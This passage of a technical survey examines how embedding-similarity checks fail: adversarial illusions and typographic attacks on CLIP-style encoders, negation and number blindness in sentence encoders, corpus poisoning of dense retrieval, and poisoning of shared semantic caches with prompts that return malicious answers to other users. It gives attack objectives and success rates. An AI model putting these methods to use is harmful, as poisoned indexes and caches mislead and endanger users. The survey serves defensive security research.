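An attacker who lacks the target encoder's weights can build an illusion on a substitute encoder and hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues used two substitutes from OpenCLIP, a family of openly available CLIP models. Illusions built on a vision transformer fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 1% of the time. Illusions built on a ResNet-50, an older type of network, fooled AudioCLIP 88% of the time and ImageBind never. This pattern matches the models the target encoders were built from, since ImageBind starts from a vision-transformer CLIP and AudioCLIP from a ResNet-50 CLIP. When Zhang and colleagues optimised each illusion against both OpenCLIP models at once, it fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time.

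The 90% figure comes from a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, which its developers provide for compatibility with CLIP. The illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version. In a conference talk, Zhang and colleagues give a success rate of 97.5% against "all victim models". That figure is the average of four rates, including two for the OpenCLIP models used to build the illusions. The evidence therefore supports transfer between closely related models. Face morphs, which aren't tuned to any encoder, transfer more widely.

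An attacker can also work without a substitute model by making random changes to a picture, querying the encoder, and keeping the changes that help, as in hash forgery. This took an average of about 19,000 queries per picture against ImageBind and 4,100 against AudioCLIP, and it worked at least 98% of the time.

Amazon sells access to an encoder called Titan but keeps its weights and design secret. In a test on 50 pictures, random search fooled Titan on 30% of them. Starting the search from illusions built on OpenCLIP raised the rate to 42%, or about six more pictures. These searches averaged about 18,000 queries per picture, which cost $1.08 at Amazon's price then. The illusions reached an average similarity of 0.42, less than the 0.47 of Titan's real pairs. To save money, Zhang and colleagues stopped each search once the label had changed, so 0.42 may not be the most an attacker could achieve.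 Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't prevent the attack, though the test doesn't show that Titan can be pushed beyond its natural similarities as ImageBind can.

### Visibly different pictures with nearly the same embedding

Unaltered photos can also collide. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large photo collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", pictures whose similarity is above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. In one pair, the difference is whether a dog faces left or right. Captions seldom mention such details, so CLIP's objective does little to make the encoder record them. A duplicate finder that used CLIP with a threshold of 0.95 would mark every one of these pairs as duplicates.

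The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. They also gave the questions to the multimodal chatbots of late 2023, many of which used CLIP to process pictures. A chatbot got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. Guessing would earn a score of 25%, and most of the chatbots scored below that.

Tong and colleagues made a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test encoders directly. It has 15 pairs of pictures for each of nine kinds of difference, and the encoder has to match two captions to the two pictures in each pair. An encoder that gives the same picture the higher score for both captions gets no credit for that pair, so an encoder can do worse than guessing on this benchmark too.

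| Encoder | Parameters | Pairs matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.4 billion | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 1.0 billion | 25.2% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5.0 billion | 33.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 0.9 billion | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 1.0 billion | 39.3% |

The largest encoder was not the best, and none matched even half of the pairs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's model, because the researchers used that model to choose the original pairs and so selected for its mistakes. Because the search also used DINOv2, it would have missed any pair that both encoders confuse.

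Later work has improved CLIP's score without solving the problem. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained three CLIP models to agree more closely with DINOv2 and gained 2.2 to 3.0 points. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports a larger gain of 14.1% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. If that means percentage points, it would raise the 19.3% in the table to about 33%, still below the original SigLIP. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns that results for a single kind of difference are unreliable, because each kind has only 15 pairs and one pair changes the score by 6.67 points.

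Sometimes the encoder records a difference in meaning that the similarity score misses. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports this for spatial direction. Developers could train a separate classifier to extract that information, but an embedding check based on cosine similarity alone would still miss it.

Newer encoders are trained with objectives that reward more visual detail. SigLIP scores each picture-caption pair separately as a match or not, instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), its successor SigLIP 2 also learns to predict hidden parts of a picture and is better at locating objects. SigLIP 2 models rank highest in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Paired with the same language model, the best of them averaged 55.0 over eleven tests, compared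 with 49.8 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. But that ranking measures how useful an encoder is to a chatbot, and an encoder can improve on it while still confusing many pairs of pictures.

### Words that override the picture

CLIP can also read text in images. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021, as *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts, that a handwritten label on an object makes CLIP classify the object as whatever is written on the label. This typographic attack resembles a perturbation-based adversarial example, but the change is plainly visible and requires only a pen.

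In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes, with an unrelated word written on each note. For each photo, an encoder had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, first with the word visible and then with it covered. Across 99 encoders, the visible words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

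| Encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

With only two options, a score of 40.1% means that OpenAI's encoder matched the image to the note more often than to the object. A larger encoder was no less vulnerable. Training data had a large effect, with one architecture scoring from 68% to 92% depending on the dataset. Encoders that divide the picture into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they can recognize smaller writing.

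Large language models can partly compensate for a weak encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues gave multimodal chatbots the same two options in a written question. A small version of LLaVA, an open chatbot that uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder, scored 39.5% with the writing visible in the image. The largest version, with the same encoder, scored 84.9%, and GPT-4o scored 96.8%. An embedding check has no language model to compensate for the encoder's errors. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) raises the concern that people could add text to images to evade CLIP-based filters for hateful content.

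Misleading words in pictures still lowered the accuracy of common CLIP models in 2026 tests. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that five encoders trained on LAION-2B averaged 81.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures and between 46% and 58% on four sets of pictures with misleading words.

Liu and colleagues traced much of the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from different places in the picture. Some heads in the last fifth of the network respond mainly to writing. Stopping them from using the picture's patches raised accuracy on attack pictures to between 71% and 77% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 points, without retraining the encoder. But the tests used fixed sets of attack pictures, so they don't show how well the method works against writing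 designed to affect the encoder through the remaining heads.

### Defences that alter or check the input

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice but that illusions depend on. Zhang and colleagues found that compressing each picture before encoding it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. They then tried an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. JPEG rounds numbers, which blocks gradient descent, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation during the search. With real JPEG compression applied, the new illusions succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

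Another defence compares a picture's embedding with those of slightly blurred, shifted or recoloured copies. In ImageBind, the average similarity to such copies was 0.88 for ordinary pictures and 0.37 for illusions, a gap wide enough to detect most illusions. For the illusions that Zhang and colleagues had made to withstand JPEG compression, it was 0.78, which overlaps with the range for ordinary pictures, although they had not designed those illusions to pass this check.

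*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called generative purification. The best version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a code, adds random noise to the code and rebuilds the picture from it. The rebuilt picture should keep what people see and lose the attacker's faint pattern. The defence does this ten times, runs the rest of the pipeline on each rebuilt picture, and takes the most common answer.

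In the main test, the attacker's label was the first choice for 62% of BindDiffusion's drawings without the defence and for none with it. The share with the attacker's label among the top five fell from 90% to 2%. These results are limited evidence for the defence, because the test used ready-made illusions and plain JPEG compression achieved the same 0% and 2%. The VAE restored the original label more often, for 43% of the drawings compared with 25% for JPEG. With no attack and no defence, the pipeline gets the label right for 42%.

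Akbarian and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, although elsewhere they say the attacker in their setting cannot optimise through the purifier. They included the VAE in the attacker's search and allowed 3,000 steps. The search generally reached a similarity of 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps without the VAE, but every attempt with it failed, and most ended below 0.19.

This is better evidence than the main test, but not enough to rely on. The attacker had fewer than half of the 7,500 steps that Zhang and colleagues used in their white-box attacks. Akbarian and colleagues also attribute the failure partly to the VAE disrupting the gradients. JPEG disrupts gradients too, and it stopped the attack only until someone found a substitute for the gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences that disrupt gradients can give a false sense of security. A harder test would average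 the gradients over many random reconstructions, or use random search as in the attack on Titan, but Akbarian and colleagues report neither.

Purification also does not remove collisions that people can see. A good reconstruction of an image preserves the direction a dog is facing and the legible text on a sticky note.

### Why a proof of robustness may not be enough

Certified robustness would replace such tests with a proof, as in the certified digit classifier. For an encoder, the proof would show that any two inputs within a distance δ of each other have embeddings within γ of each other, whatever the attack. Zhang and colleagues knew of no multimodal encoder with such a guarantee, and they argue that even a perfect proof would leave a problem unsolved.

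Choosing δ is difficult because of the trade-off between sensitivity and invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in images of digits. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, changing pixels by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaves a picture looking much the same, while another change of less than 0.3 makes it look like a different picture.

The example shows that no single distance is right for every picture, but a more limited guarantee could still be useful. The illusions in the main experiments changed pixels by at most 16/255, or about 0.06, so a proof covering changes up to that size, with a small enough γ, would stop them and force attackers to make larger changes. But even at 16/255, the guarantee would be wrong for some pictures, such as the cat that can be made to look like a shower curtain.

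Zhang and colleagues also argue that, even with a distance that matched human judgement, an attacker might still be able to construct an input closer to a caption than the real picture is, because real pictures lie so far from their own captions. Preventing this would require training to bring real pairs much closer together, which the contrastive loss barely rewards.

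## Sentence embeddings as tests of meaning and fact

Developers compare sentence embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing, whether a chatbot's answer agrees with its source, or whether a stored answer fits a new question. They treat high similarity as a sign that two texts agree. But "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an encoder may give them almost the same embedding.

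### How sentence encoders learn

Training usually has two stages. In the first, a language model learns to predict words from the words around them. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) explain in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that words appearing in the same contexts therefore get similar vectors, even when they are opposites. For example, both "good" and "bad" can complete the sentence "This movie is so...".

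The second stage is contrastive training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The other texts in the batch are mostly about something else, so the encoder can tell them apart from the match by topic alone. A batch seldom contains the right passage with a "not" added, so ignoring the "not" barely raises the encoder's loss. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites research that found antonyms embedded close together even by encoders with large-scale contrastive training.

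Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that using a single vector for a whole text adds to the problem. If a text has to lie close to each of the things it mentions, x₁ and x₂, its best position is roughly their normalised sum:

e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖.

A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same embedding. The argument adapts a proof about idealised embedding spaces like CLIP's. Real encoders register word order to some degree, so the argument describes a tendency toward similar embeddings rather than identical ones.

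Text length also affects how much a one-word change lowers the similarity. Suppose an embedding were the sum of n word vectors, all of the same length and at right angles to each other. Replacing one word would leave a cosine similarity of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five words, 0.95 for twenty and 0.99 for a hundred. With a threshold of 0.95, a check built on this encoder would miss any one-word change in a text of twenty words or more, even one that reversed the meaning.

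### Measured similarities

Real encoders can give a sentence and its negation very similar encodings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) inserts "not" into a 44-word sentence about the availability of research grants. The SONAR encoder gives the original and negated sentences a similarity of 0.98, higher than the 0.96 it gives two affirmative versions that differ by two words. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), sentences were closer to their own negations than to unrelated sentences in 99.27% of cases. This is reasonable for a search engine, since a sentence and its negation share a topic, but the negated pairs also scored about as high as pairs in the second most similar of five groups.

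Sentence encoders also handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, thirteen encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Encoders built on large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for older ones. One encoder had the best result, 74%, on numbers such as 0.8.

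In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 encoders on physical quantities. In both of the encoders they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. When the test was to pick which of two quantities was nearer to a third, the encoders were right 68% of the time on average and 75% at best. Larger and newer encoders had no clear advantage. Opitz and Michail also trained a simple model to extract information about size from the embeddings. On quantities it had not seen, this raised average accuracy only from 67% to 68%, so replacing cosine similarity with a better-weighted formula would not help much.

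### Separating meaning from wording

High similarity between opposites would do little harm if real paraphrases scored higher, but they did not in the deployed check that Frias (2026) examined in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. The check, a "drift guard", compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. All scored at least 0.83, so the guard raised no alarm. One rewrite, which scored 0.96, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness.

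It raised none for 15 faithful rewrites either, so the threshold was clearly too low, and the 0 out of 56 does not show how a better threshold would do. Even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of changed instructions caught and the share of faithful ones approved) never exceeded 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The guard was especially poor at ranking rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity.

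Frias attributes this to how people write. They usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's texts, natural reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%. A similarity score based on wording will therefore rate reversals as closer to the original than restatements.

To separate the two effects, Frias built pairs in which reversals and faithful rewrites shared the same number of words with the original. Frias measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal. Without matching, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, so every reversal in those tests scored higher than every faithful rewrite. With matching, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two best encoders reached between 0.79 and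 0.90 in the tests that compared reversals with paraphrases at high word overlap.

So some encoders record the reversal, but differences in wording affect the score more. The best thresholds for similarly worded and differently worded pairs typically differed by 0.26, so one fixed threshold can't suit both. These results come from a single-author study of short instructions, with ten pairs per condition and labels from only one person. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) used a different test, comparing negations with harmless insertions, and also found that some encoders distinguished the two and others didn't.

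### Certifying that an attack kept the meaning

Researchers who study attacks on text classifiers were early users of such a check. A typical attack replaces words in a film review with synonyms until the classifier changes its label from positive to negative. This counts as the classifier's mistake only if the review still means the same thing. Pixel limits have no obvious equivalent for words, so many attacks use a sentence encoder instead. If F is the classifier and S the similarity score, the attack software accepts an altered text x* when

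F(x*) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x*) ≥ ε.

Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that the encoder, rather than the classifier, may be at fault. In one example, a classifier has to decide whether a statement follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". It correctly accepts "Two men are sitting down". An attack then changes the statement to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly finds a contradiction. But the encoder scores the two statements as similar, so the software records an error by the classifier. Morris calls a text that fools the similarity check a second-order adversarial example, to distinguish it from a first-order one, which passes the check legitimately and fools the classifier.

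Morris searched for second-order examples by swapping at least three words per text for their antonyms and using a language model to filter out unlikely wording. At any threshold, synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks on the similarity check. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) also did better than BERTScore, a measure that compares texts word by word, in all nine comparisons. Morris concludes that USE is an effective check.

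That conclusion is too favourable for two reasons. One antonym is often enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, and many sentences don't contain three words with usable antonyms, so the search missed easier ways to fool the encoder. The comparison also counts every synonym attack that passed the check as first-order, although nobody asked human readers whether the meaning had stayed the same.

Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler, a common synonym attack, with USE as the check on meaning, then had five people rate 100 of the successful examples from each of four datasets. In the table, the middle column is the last column divided by the first.

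| Texts | Attack success according to USE | Successes that kept their meaning | Success after removing the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 96.4% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% |

Herel and colleagues write that "up to 70%" of such examples should be discarded, but their figures range from 57% to 92%, with an average of 71%. The Yelp reviews were by far the longest texts, so their result is consistent with one changed word having less effect on the embedding of a longer text.

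TextFooler's search tends to fool USE, although it wasn't designed to. The software tries many replacement words and keeps those that push the classifier towards another label. Words that change the sentiment do this very well, so the search favours changes of meaning that the encoder does not detect. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a research method. Many of the resulting "errors" were correct answers by the classifier, as with the MNIST digits that people read differently after an attack.

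A stricter version of the attack, with higher similarity thresholds and a grammar check, removes most of the bad examples but also nearly all the others. With USE, this version succeeded on at most 2.6% of texts in any dataset. Herel and colleagues instead built a new encoder by averaging the embeddings of seven classifiers trained on human labels. USE gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty". The new encoder gives 0.63 for the "bad" sentence and 0.95 for the "tasty" one. On Yelp, using the new encoder raised the share of successful examples that kept their meaning from 8% to 42%.

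That is a large improvement, though more than half still changed meaning. The test also favoured the new encoder, because several of the encoder's seven classifiers were trained on sentiment labels, including labels for Yelp reviews. The encoder had no comparable training for detecting a changed dose or date.

### Planting documents in a search index

In dense retrieval, a search engine uses an encoder to embed every document in advance and each query as it arrives, then returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. If anyone can publish a page that the engine will index, an attacker can write one whose embedding is close to those of popular queries, even if the page answers none of them. Adding such documents is called corpus poisoning.

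Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, describe an attacker who doesn't know what people will search for, but has the encoder's weights and a document that already ranks highly. The attack has three steps:

1. Encode the good document, keeping a separate vector for each word or piece of a word.
2. Use a small network to shift these vectors.
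3. Use a second network, trained to recover text from such vectors, to turn the shifted ones back into words.

The small network learns by minimising

loss = MSE − min(CE, 5).

MSE is the mean squared difference between the old and new vectors, so minimizing this term keeps the new document's embedding close to the original's. CE, the cross-entropy, rises as the original words become less probable, so subtracting it drives the wording away from the original. The cap of 5 stops the CE term from dominating. In one case, a sentence about lending money to people and collecting interest became "you. to to to money to taxes. taxes tax.", which has a similar embedding.

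Li and colleagues tested the attack on the SimLM encoder, with up to 100 queries from each of six datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the planted document ranked above at least one relevant document. The table also shows how often the planted document reached the first ten results.

| Dataset | Relevant documents per query | Planted document outranked a relevant one | Planted document in the top ten |
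|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 1.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Natural Questions | 1.2 | 42% | 49% |
| FiQA | 2.6 | 76% | 37% |
| Touché-2020 | 19.0 | 99% | 42% |
| TREC DL 20 | 66.8 | 96% | 50% |
| TREC DL 19 | 95.4 | 98% | 43% |

The success rate varies from 4% to 99%, largely because the definition of success is lenient when a query has many relevant documents. On TREC DL 19, documents made by adding random noise to the vectors "succeeded" 74% of the time but reached the top ten for only 2% of queries. The top-ten column is a better guide. Planted nonsense appeared in the first ten results for between a third and half of the queries. Three experts checked 30 planted documents and judged that 90% did not answer the query.

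HotFlip, an older method that swaps words one at a time, reached the top ten more often, for 45% to 77% of queries. Its text is so unnatural that a filter can catch it by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Li and colleagues' documents had much lower perplexity, and on Quora it was hard to tell them from real ones by this measure. They also transferred better than HotFlip's to most of the other search models the researchers tried. Retraining SimLM on examples of the attack reduced the attack's success rate by only 7.9% in relative terms.

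Ordinary documents can also cause errors. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a filter that drops a search result as redundant if its similarity to another exceeds 0.95. When Frias gave this filter two documents that disagreed, it dropped one of them in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the encoder, so a user could see only one side.

One remedy is to add the missing examples to the training data. Ralev and colleagues at the database company Redis trained encoders on passages paired with near-copies that differed by a negation, a swapped role or a reversed direction. The embeddings of negated and reversed sentences moved further from those of the originals, though the improvement was less clear for swapped roles. But search quality on unfamiliar datasets fell by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one.

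Ralev and colleagues see this as a trade-off built into single-vector embeddings. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause, because they fixed the total training time, and training on near-copies left less of it for ordinary searches. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also describes training an encoder on artificial examples of negation, and reports comparable performance on general tests afterwards. The loss therefore seems to depend on how the encoder is trained.

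The other option is to use embeddings only to find candidates and let a second program compare the texts in detail. Ralev and colleagues tried several such programs, which receive the similarity of every word in one text to every word in the other. MaxSim, a standard method, adds up the scores of the best match for each word. It improved search results but gave near-copies almost perfect scores, because nearly every word in "the man bit the dog" has an exact match in "the dog bit the man". A program that improves search results may therefore still be a poor test of whether two sentences mean the same. A small transformer that learned from the whole grid of similarities was much better at rejecting near-copies.

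### Checking an answer against its source

Many chatbots look up documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They still sometimes produce hallucinations, here meaning claims that the documents don't support. A cheap way to look for these is to embed the answer and the documents and flag the answer if it isn't close to any of them:

score = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between the answer and any document).

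Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested this check with the threshold set to catch 95% of hallucinations. With about 600 known hallucinations, that puts the threshold near their 30th lowest score. The main measure is then the false-positive rate, the share of faithful answers that the check also flags. Sinha's main results use the average of three scores: the one above, a similarity score for individual words, and the output of a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

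| Test set | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they are about something other than the document. Sinha describes the other three sets as real errors by language models, and the check was of little use on them. On HaluEval, hallucinations scored 0.33 on average and faithful answers 0.30, so a threshold low enough to catch nearly all the hallucinations also flagged every faithful answer. The embedding score alone did no better, even with a large commercial encoder from OpenAI.

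Sinha also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge HaluEval answers directly. It flagged 7% of the faithful answers but caught only 67% of the hallucinations, so its 7% can't be fairly compared with the 100% in the table. Sinha estimates that a similarity check set to catch 67% of hallucinations would flag about 78% of faithful answers. The language model is still far better, though nobody has shown that it could catch 95% without many more false alarms.

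The study has other weaknesses. It is the work of one independent researcher, and some of the samples are small. Of the 238 WikiBio texts, 92% contain hallucinations, which leaves about 19 faithful ones. With only 19 texts, a measured rate of 50% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Sinha also writes that the score's direction is reversed between WikiBio and HaluEval, but the reported averages are higher for hallucinations in both sets.

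Sinha uses the supposed reversal to argue that errors become harder to detect as training makes models more fluent. The evidence is weak because it compares an old model's biographies with a newer model's answers to questions. Within RAGTruth, which covers several models, the false-positive rate was 89% for OpenAI's models, 88% for Mistral's and 86% for Llama 2.

Other results support the narrower claim that similarity is a poor measure of correctness. LlamaIndex, another toolkit, includes a grader that accepts an answer if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. In Frias's tests, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that a reference answer and its negation scored as highly similar.

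This can all happen without an attacker. Language models learn to write text that fits its context, so their errors tend to be on the right subject and use the source's vocabulary, which is what the encoder measures. Sinha read 30 of the HaluEval examples and found that 87% of the errors were subtle rewordings or plausible-looking inferences.

### Comparing answers with each other

Embeddings can be more useful for detecting hallucinations when the comparison is between several answers to one question. A model that doesn't know someone's birthplace may name a different town each time. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, use this to detect confabulations, errors that vary because the model is uncertain. They ask for ten answers, attach the question to each, embed them, and give every pair a weight:

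w = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two embeddings. The best value of σ was 0.1, the lowest they tried. For embeddings of length 1, this gives a weight of 0.37 at a cosine similarity of 0.99 and less than 0.01 at 0.95, so only nearly identical answers count as agreeing.

The weights form a network of answers, and the method uses von Neumann entropy to measure how evenly the answers spread across it. With the paper's settings, the entropy would be about 1.3 if all ten answers were identical, 2.0 if they formed two unrelated groups of five, and 2.3 if no two agreed. A high value is a warning that the model may be guessing.

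Sankalpana and colleagues tested this on six language models and five sets of questions. The AUROC averaged 0.793 over the 30 combinations, meaning that a question the model got wrong had a higher entropy than one it got right about 79% of the time. This was the best average among the methods they compared, although in head-to-head comparisons the method performed roughly as well as semantic entropy, an established method that needs a separate model to compare the meanings of answers.

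The result does not conflict with Sinha's, because the method tests whether a model is consistent, not whether an answer agrees with a document. In four of the five sets, the models were given no document. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is low and the method misses the error. All six models were older and had about 7 billion parameters, and newer models may make different kinds of errors.

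## Semantic caches that return another question's answer

A semantic cache saves the cost of running a language model by reusing old answers. It stores each question with its answer, and returns that answer when a new question's embedding is close enough to the stored question's. "How tall is Mont Blanc?" and "What is the height of Mont Blanc?" then need one run of the model instead of two. But the cache relies on sentence encoders, which often place a question very close to one that needs a different answer. If many people share the cache, the stored question may also come from an attacker.

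### How a saving became a security decision

A simpler cache returns a stored answer only if the new question matches letter for letter, which limits how often it can help. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, describe how GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, handles a new question instead:

1. Encode the question and find the few stored questions with the closest embeddings.
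2. Score these candidates with a second, more accurate model.
3. If the best score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, return the answer stored with that question. This is called a hit.
4. Otherwise, run the language model and store the new question with its answer.

Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS and Alibaba offer similar caches to companies that build on their clouds, but they use one encoder for the first two steps. AWS's default threshold is lower, at 0.75.

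One person rarely asks the same thing twice, so most of the saving comes from reusing answers across people. Any user can therefore add a cache entry that any other user can receive. The similarity threshold was originally meant to balance savings against accuracy, but it has become an integrity boundary, which is supposed to keep one person's input out of other people's answers. Wu and colleagues blame the lack of access control, which also made older internet caches vulnerable.

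A false entry in a cache can do more direct harm than a false page in a search index, because the cache returns the planted answer unchanged. A chatbot that searches for documents still runs its language model on what it finds, and the model may ignore a planted page. The cached "answer" can also be code, a database query or an action for an AI agent to carry out.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

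Caches also make mistakes on ordinary questions. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports a test of GPTCache's design on pairs of questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits would return an answer that didn't fit the question. Raising the threshold to 0.97 reduced this to 3%, but the cache then found only about a fifth of the correct matches. Prompts that follow a template are harder still. In a test reported in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), all of GPTCache's hits were wrong on shopping instructions that differed in details such as the item and its price.

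Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. At a threshold of 0.90, only 15.8% of the hits were valid, meaning that the benchmark's labels put both prompts in the same group. This is far worse than the Quora result, despite the higher threshold. The two tests used different prompts and different encoders, and the same similarity score can mean different things in different encoders. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, found that 500 pairs of paraphrased questions all matched at a threshold of 0.62 with MiniLM, the encoder in the Quora test, and at 0.89 with e5, the encoder in the LMArena test. A threshold of 0.90 is therefore much less strict with e5 than with MiniLM.

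### The fuzzy-hash argument

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that semantic caches are vulnerable by design. (This group is not the one that studied adversarial illusions, but it shares three authors with *Similarity Is Not Validity*.) They treat the embedding as a fuzzy hash, the text equivalent of a perceptual hash for images. The avalanche effect that protects a cryptographic hash from collisions would make a cache miss every rephrased question. Lowering the similarity threshold lets more rephrasings match, but also enlarges the region around each question where an attacker's prompt can fall.

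They apply the same argument to semantic KV caches, which reuse a model's intermediate calculations instead of its finished answers. Some of these caches turn the embedding into bits with random hyperplanes, as NeuralHash does, and require the bits to match.

The argument explains why an attacker can approach a target gradually, as in hash forgery, but it doesn't prove that every cache must confuse questions with different meanings. A rule that accepted exactly the questions with the same answer would have a high hit rate and no harmful collisions. However, it would have to judge perfectly which questions share an answer, much as Tramèr and colleagues' ideal distance would have to label every image correctly. So security conflicts with using an approximate test of meaning that takes little compute, not with reusing answers.

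Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of hits that are wrong. Let h be the probability that a question gets a hit, and r the probability that reusing the stored answer for it would be correct. Then

Pr(wrong answer, given a hit) ≥ 1 − r/h.

Suppose r is 0.30 and h is 0.40. Out of 100 questions, the cache answers 40, but reuse would be correct for only 30. Even if all 30 are among the hits, the other 10 hits are wrong, which is 25% of hits. The share is higher if the cache misses any of the 30.

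The bound is uninformative whenever h is no larger than r. If the cache answers only 20 of the 100 questions, the formula gives 1 − 0.30/0.20 = −0.5, so anywhere from none to all of the 20 hits could be wrong.

The proof doesn't use embeddings, and the bound would hold even for a cache that chose its hits at random. The bound also applies to the ordinary mix of questions that a service receives. An attacker's single planted prompt barely changes either probability, so a cache for which the bound is zero may still be easy to attack. Nor is a bound of 25% a measure of how much work it takes to find a collision, which has to be determined by experiment.

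### Planting an answer

The attacker needs a prompt that makes the language model produce a harmful answer and whose embedding is close to that of an innocent question. Zhang and colleagues search for wording that minimises

1 − similarity(attacker's prompt, innocent question) + λ × perplexity.

The perplexity term, weighted by λ, keeps a filter from flagging the prompt as gibberish. The attacker submits the prompt like any other user, and the service itself stores the answer.

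In the main test, Zhang and colleagues used 50 harmless questions from Natural Questions and malicious instructions from a collection of 4,185. They planted each attack prompt in a cache and then asked the harmless question. GPTCache, with a threshold of 0.8, returned the planted answer 86.9% of the time, and 81.1% of the questions got a response that followed the malicious instruction. The hit rate for a semantic KV cache was 85.8%.

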